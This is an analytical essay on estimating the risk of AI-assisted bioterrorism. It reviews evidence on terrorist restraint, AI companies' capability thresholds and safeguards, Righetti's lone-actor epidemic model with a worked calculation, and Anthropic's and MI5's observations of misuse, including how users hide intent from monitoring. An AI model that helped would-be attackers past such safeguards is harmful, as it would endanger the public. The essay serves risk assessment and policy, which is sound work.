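Abandoned plots mostly point to inability. Binder knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves gave up, and in 12 of them the same people went on to plan a conventional attack. A couple living in Britain, for example, turned from ricin to a bomb in 2016. These people still wanted to kill, so they had probably found the first weapon too difficult or too unreliable. Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore who compared the CBRN programmes of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, also attributes the outcome mainly to a lack of technical capability and the difficulty of getting materials. The failed ricin plots and Aum are also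 examples of inability.

The Islamic State is harder to classify. It had money, territory and tens of thousands of recruits, and it used poison gas repeatedly, so it clearly had no general objection to such weapons. Iraqi forces found thousands of files about biological warfare on a detainee's laptop in 2014. Yet the group put its effort into chemical weapons, which do not spread from person to person. In the CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian offer a possible reason, which is that even the Islamic State has constituents and would not want large numbers of them to fall ill. But its chemical weapons were crude, so it may have been unable to make biological weapons even if it wanted them. Binder attributes insurgents' slight interest in biological weapons to limited technical resources, but adds that they may also have judged these weapons not worth the trouble.

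Radiological weapons seem to be a clearer test of whether attackers hold back, because difficulty alone does not seem to explain why they haven't been used. Dolnik thought a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material, would be much less demanding than a mass-casualty biological weapon, and he wondered why nobody had used one. But such a bomb would frighten far more people than it killed, so a group that wanted mass deaths would have little use for it, while a group that wanted a large audience should have found it ideal. The lack of attacks therefore fits poorly with Jenkins's dictum too, and perhaps the conservatism that Byman and Subrahmanian describe explains it better than either restraint or inability.

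The strongest evidence of restraint is how rarely attackers use weapons that nearly anyone can use. Dolnik asked why a group that wanted as many deaths as possible would not attack more often, in more places, with what it already had. In the United States, guns are easy to get and vehicles are everywhere. Islamic State supporters carried out the Orlando shooting and used vehicles to kill eight people in Manhattan in 2017 and 14 in New Orleans in 2025. Such attacks are uncommon, and a lack of technical skill cannot be the reason. The police prevent some of them, but it is hard to believe that large numbers of Americans want to kill crowds of strangers for a cause and are waiting only for a better weapon.

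That reasoning is weaker for the few people who could not achieve their aims with a gun, and the past may be a poor guide to what they will do. If technical barriers account for much of the record, it will become less reassuring as those barriers fall. In August 2026 scientists at Stanford University announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses. None was dangerous to people, and the work still required a specialised laboratory, but nobody could have done it a few years earlier. Terrorists are also often well educated. Of the 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks between 1993 and 2005, more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees.

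The restraint of well-known groups is also limited evidence about unknown groups and individuals. Dolnik found that most chemical and biological plots had come from previously unknown actors. He worried about small cells that adopted al-Qaeda's ideology without taking its orders, because no leadership with a long-term strategy could tell them to stop. Byman and Subrahmanian likewise see the bigger danger in cults and in nihilists who have no constituents. In 2008 Dolnik could take some comfort that the least inhibited cells were also the least capable. Many could not carry out even an ordinary bombing without getting caught.

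## How estimates of AI-assisted attack count willing attackers

AI companies mostly plan for a willing attacker without estimating how many there are. They set capability thresholds, the levels of performance at which they think a model needs stronger safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the main biological threshold at the point where a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Anthropic likewise designed the safeguards on its 2025 Claude models mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons. Both companies assume the novice wants the weapon and test whether a model would help him get it.

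According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's tests in 2025 clearly showed that its models were well below the level needed to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but the company can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

Leaving intent out of a threshold makes sense for a company, which can test a model but can't survey the world for would-be mass murderers. And if one attack could kill millions, one willing person may be enough to justify the safeguards. But a threshold is little help in estimating how likely an attack is, because a model would get the same test result whether there were five willing attackers or 5,000.

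Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who joined Anthropic in 2025, has argued that few people could build a weapon of mass destruction, few would want to use one, and hardly anyone belongs to both groups. An AI system that gave expert help to anyone who asked could give willing attackers the ability they lack. Jenkins had said something similar about nuclear weapons in 1977. Karnofsky's argument doesn't require AI to make anyone more murderous, but it does require that some people are already willing to use such a weapon, and the size of the danger depends on how many.

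### Righetti's model

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, has tried to estimate that number in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). The paper takes a narrow case, an epidemic that a lone actor starts on purpose. It defines a lone actor as an individual or a group of up to five who take no direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. Bruce Ivins and Omar Mateen fit this definition, but Aum does not because more than five of its members worked on weapons. The paper defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

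The model therefore leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person. Righetti suggests reading his result as a lower bound on total biological risk. He chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could improve their chances the most.

He divides potential attackers into three groups: about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. All of them could afford the equipment. For each group he estimates how many could make a known virus in a laboratory, how many of those could also manage the practical side of an attack, and how many of these capable people would try in a given year, which he calls the radicalization rate. He then assumes that each release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic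 and that each epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average.

His evidence includes case studies, comparisons with other kinds of event, interviews with experts and a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), collected forecasts from 46 subject-matter experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction.

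Willing attackers also differ in how long they would persist. Righetti counts people as trying if they put in at least a month of effort. As a rule of thumb, he estimates that about half of them drop out each time the required effort doubles, so 32% last three months, 8% last a year and 4% last two years. He based this on past plots and the survey, and checked it against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. These are loose comparisons, but there is hardly any data on how long would-be bioterrorists persist. If the rule is roughly right, most willing novices give up long before they acquire the skills, and AI would have to make them competent within three to six months to change the outcome much.

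In Righetti's main AI scenario, a system passes two tests. A randomised trial finds that it raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work by ten percentage points, and a panel of judges rates the attack plans it helps people write as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that, before any new safeguards, the annual chance of a lone-actor epidemic would rise from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02 to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15 to 12.75%), and deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, he estimates that the chance would be 1.3% and deaths would be 52,000 a year.

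The death figures are medians, the middle results of many simulations. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice the published 2,000, because a few enormous epidemics raise the average well above the median. The average is the relevant figure for comparing the cost of safeguards with the deaths they might prevent.

Righetti paid six experts and five superforecasters to review a draft and make their own estimates. One of the experts was Gary Ackerman, who had worked with Binder on the Maryland database. The reviewers' median estimate was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, and from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000. This is weak confirmation, since they had read Righetti's reasoning before giving their own numbers. The medians also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed; some gave ranges that did not overlap. The experts thought AI would make about 350,000 people capable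 of producing a virus, compared with Righetti's estimate of 981,000. The superforecasters' range for the attempt rate among science graduates was about three times as high as his.

### A worked example

The annual probability of an epidemic is roughly

0.2 × the sum, over the three groups, of people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate.

The table uses Righetti's central values. The operational success rate is 65% for the biologists and 26% for the other two groups in both scenarios. (His summary table labels this row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but he uses the numbers as success rates in the body of his report.) The last column and all the results below are this report's own calculations. They differ slightly from the published figures, which come from simulations.

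| Group | People | Laboratory success, baseline → AI | Attempts per million capable people a year, baseline → AI | Expected attacks per 1,000 years, baseline → AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 5.9 → 11.7 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 1.6 → 34.3 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.5 → 10.4 |
| Total | about 220 million | | | 7.9 → 56.4 |

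For the biologists at baseline, 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.65 gives 19,500 capable people. At 0.3 attempts per million a year, they would carry out about six attacks in a thousand years. All three groups together would carry out about eight, and one in five of those would cause an epidemic. The chance of an epidemic is therefore 0.16% a year, or one in about 630 years. In the AI scenario, it is 1.1% a year, or one in about 90 years.

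Much of this increase comes from more attempts rather than greater skill. Righetti assumes that easier attacks tempt more people to try, so he doubles the attempt rate for everyone except the biologists. Like Jenkins's similar worry about nuclear weapons, this is a reasonable guess, but Righetti has no data on how much temptation AI would add. If attempt rates stay at their baseline values, the risk in the AI scenario falls by some 40%, from 1.1% to about 0.7%.

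Tempting more people to try raises the risk this much only because AI has also made people more capable. Doubling the same attempt rates without improving skill would raise the baseline from 0.16% to just 0.20%. Righetti emphasises this interaction and thinks risk assessments that omit it may be much too low.

If he has instead overestimated intent tenfold in every group, both results fall tenfold, to 0.016% and 0.11%. The risk in the AI scenario is still seven times the baseline, so the overall level of intent doesn't affect whether AI makes an attack more likely. But the added risk falls from about one percentage point a year to a tenth of a point, which matters when deciding how much money or inconvenience the safeguards are worth.

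AI also changes who the likely attacker is. In the model, biologists account for about three quarters of expected attacks at baseline and about one fifth in the AI scenario. Biologists like Ivins already have the training and often an employer who knows them. Most of the expected attackers in the AI scenario are people whom nobody has a professional reason to watch, and there is even less evidence about their intentions.

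### Where the attempt rate comes from

Righetti considers the attempt rate especially hard to estimate. He tried four methods, and they disagree by several orders of magnitude.

He began with past attempts to get CBRN weapons. The Maryland database contains 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom seem to have had scientific degrees. For cases like these, he considered whether the person would plausibly have tried to start an epidemic if able to. A colleague, Rose Hadshar, compiled a separate set of cases and found about two science graduates who might have. Two cases in roughly 200 million person-years (one person-year is one person living for one year) give a rate of 0.01 per million person-years. With only two cases, chance alone makes the top of the 95% interval for the rate about 30 times the bottom. Both cases also depend on judgement about what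 a person would have done with abilities he never had.

Righetti next looked at violence that leaves better records, including mass shootings, serial killings, pilots who crash their own aircraft and plots to assassinate American presidents. He thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than any of these, but also that records miss many attempts. He assumed these two corrections roughly cancel and used the rate of known assassination plots, about 32 in 400 million person-years, or 0.1 per million. It is unclear why the wish to kill a president should be about as common as the wish to kill thousands of strangers. The denominator is also odd, because Americans have lived through nearly 20 billion person-years since 1945. Righetti must have divided by a much smaller population, and dividing by all Americans would give a rate about fifty times lower.

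For his third method, he took estimates of how many people hold any of three ideologies that might justify killing most of humanity, and multiplied them by the share of people with other extreme beliefs who act on them violently. The result is between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million, a 500-fold range. He treats it as a lower bound because he covered only three ideologies and people also have other motives. But it could also be too high, since someone who would assault a political opponent may still be horrified by the idea of an epidemic.

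The survey gave much higher numbers, from 1 to 100 attempts a year per million biologists and from 0.01 to 100 per million science graduates. The top figure of 100 is hard to believe. The American homicide rate is 50 to 80 per million, so at that figure a biologist would be more likely to try to start an epidemic in a given year than the average American is to be murdered. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question, and he treats the survey as an upper bound.

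He gave the survey less weight than the historical comparisons and settled on 0.3 per million for the biologists, 0.03 for the science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. The biologists get a higher rate because they know the option exists and have a better chance of success. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. For both groups of graduates, his 90% interval runs from a tenth of the central value to ten times it.

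The record provides a crude check on these rates. If they applied to everyone in the three groups, including people without the skill, about 2.6 people a year would spend a month or more trying to start an epidemic. That is more than 80 people between 1993 and 2024, but the database has 13 who pursued biological agents of any kind. Either most such people never come to public attention or the rates are too high, at least for people with little chance of success.

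Unreported plots could easily account for the gap. American state and local authorities have no duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they stop, and police sometimes prefer to keep a case quiet. The public record has only about eight American ricin incidents this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts Righetti interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year had such intentions, at least 30 times the recorded rate. Ricin cases are a poor guide to how many people would try to start an epidemic, because a poison appeals to people who want to kill one person. Still, an undercount of that size would change the estimated risk more than AI does in Righetti's model.

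The rate may also change over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and news coverage of one attack can inspire others. A thirty-year average would not reflect such a wave until it was well under way.

### People without a group

Most of the restraints Jenkins described work through a group or its supporters, and Righetti's model is about people who have neither. In a cell of five, one member might still inform on the others. Someone working alone is restrained mostly by conscience, the availability of easier weapons and the difficulty of the task, which AI may reduce.

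The other half of the dictum, that terrorists want many people watching, can still apply. Some of Righetti's interviewees named Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", as someone who might have pursued a virus if modern biology had been more accessible. Kaczynski had no organisation, but he wanted an audience. He killed three people with bombs over 17 years, then used the threat of more bombings to get his manifesto into the newspapers. In two studies Righetti cites, 21 to 26% of lone actors revealed specific details of their plans beforehand, which gives the police a chance to stop them.

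An attacker who wants attention may still want to kill many people. Righetti notes that an attacker might choose an epidemic because nobody has done it before and the world would be certain to notice. A lone actor who wants fame and has no support to lose can want both a large audience and mass deaths.

The dictum and the attempt rate also describe different populations. Jenkins was writing about terrorists, who are already committed to political violence, while Righetti's rate covers everyone with the necessary skill, nearly all of whom have never considered hurting anybody. Even an exact figure for the share of terrorists who want mass deaths would not give the attempt rate, because the next attacker may be someone no terrorism researcher would have counted. The dictum is more informative about organised groups, which the model leaves out.

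### What Anthropic and MI5 have seen

AI companies can now observe some of what people try to do with their systems. These observations can leave intent unclear, though they might seem a better guide to it than presidential assassinations. Anthropic describes five cases from 2026 in which people used its models for biological research that could support weapons development. All five involved working scientists, several of them on state-supported projects. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

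These cases are about as far as possible from Righetti's lone actors, and they all come from one company, which chose them because they were notable. They are useful mainly because they show how little we can learn about a person's intent from what they type. The same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that users don't announce "in a comic book kind of way" that they want to kill everybody. Anthropic regards open malice as a sign that a user is probably not very sophisticated. Some scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

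The five cases include no one who declared an intent to commit mass murder, but this is only slightly reassuring. A competent attacker would have kept quiet, and an incompetent one might not have seemed notable enough to include.

In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that terrorists were "seeking to exploit AI to improve reconnaissance and attack methodologies" (Adler, 2026, *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*). *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that they are already exploiting it and that McCallum announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre. His claim about biological weapons was more tentative, that AI could "change the stakes", in the words of CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026).

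McCallum's warning about reconnaissance and methods concerns what terrorists want now, which fits Juelich's account of Boko Haram, whose members used AI for conventional attacks. His warning about biological weapons concerns what AI might make possible and is compatible with almost any attempt rate. Righetti thinks government agencies with private information have more ways to narrow estimates of that rate than outside researchers do. A security service that knows how many people it has investigated for wanting such a weapon, including those never brought to court, could replace some of Righetti's guesses with a count.
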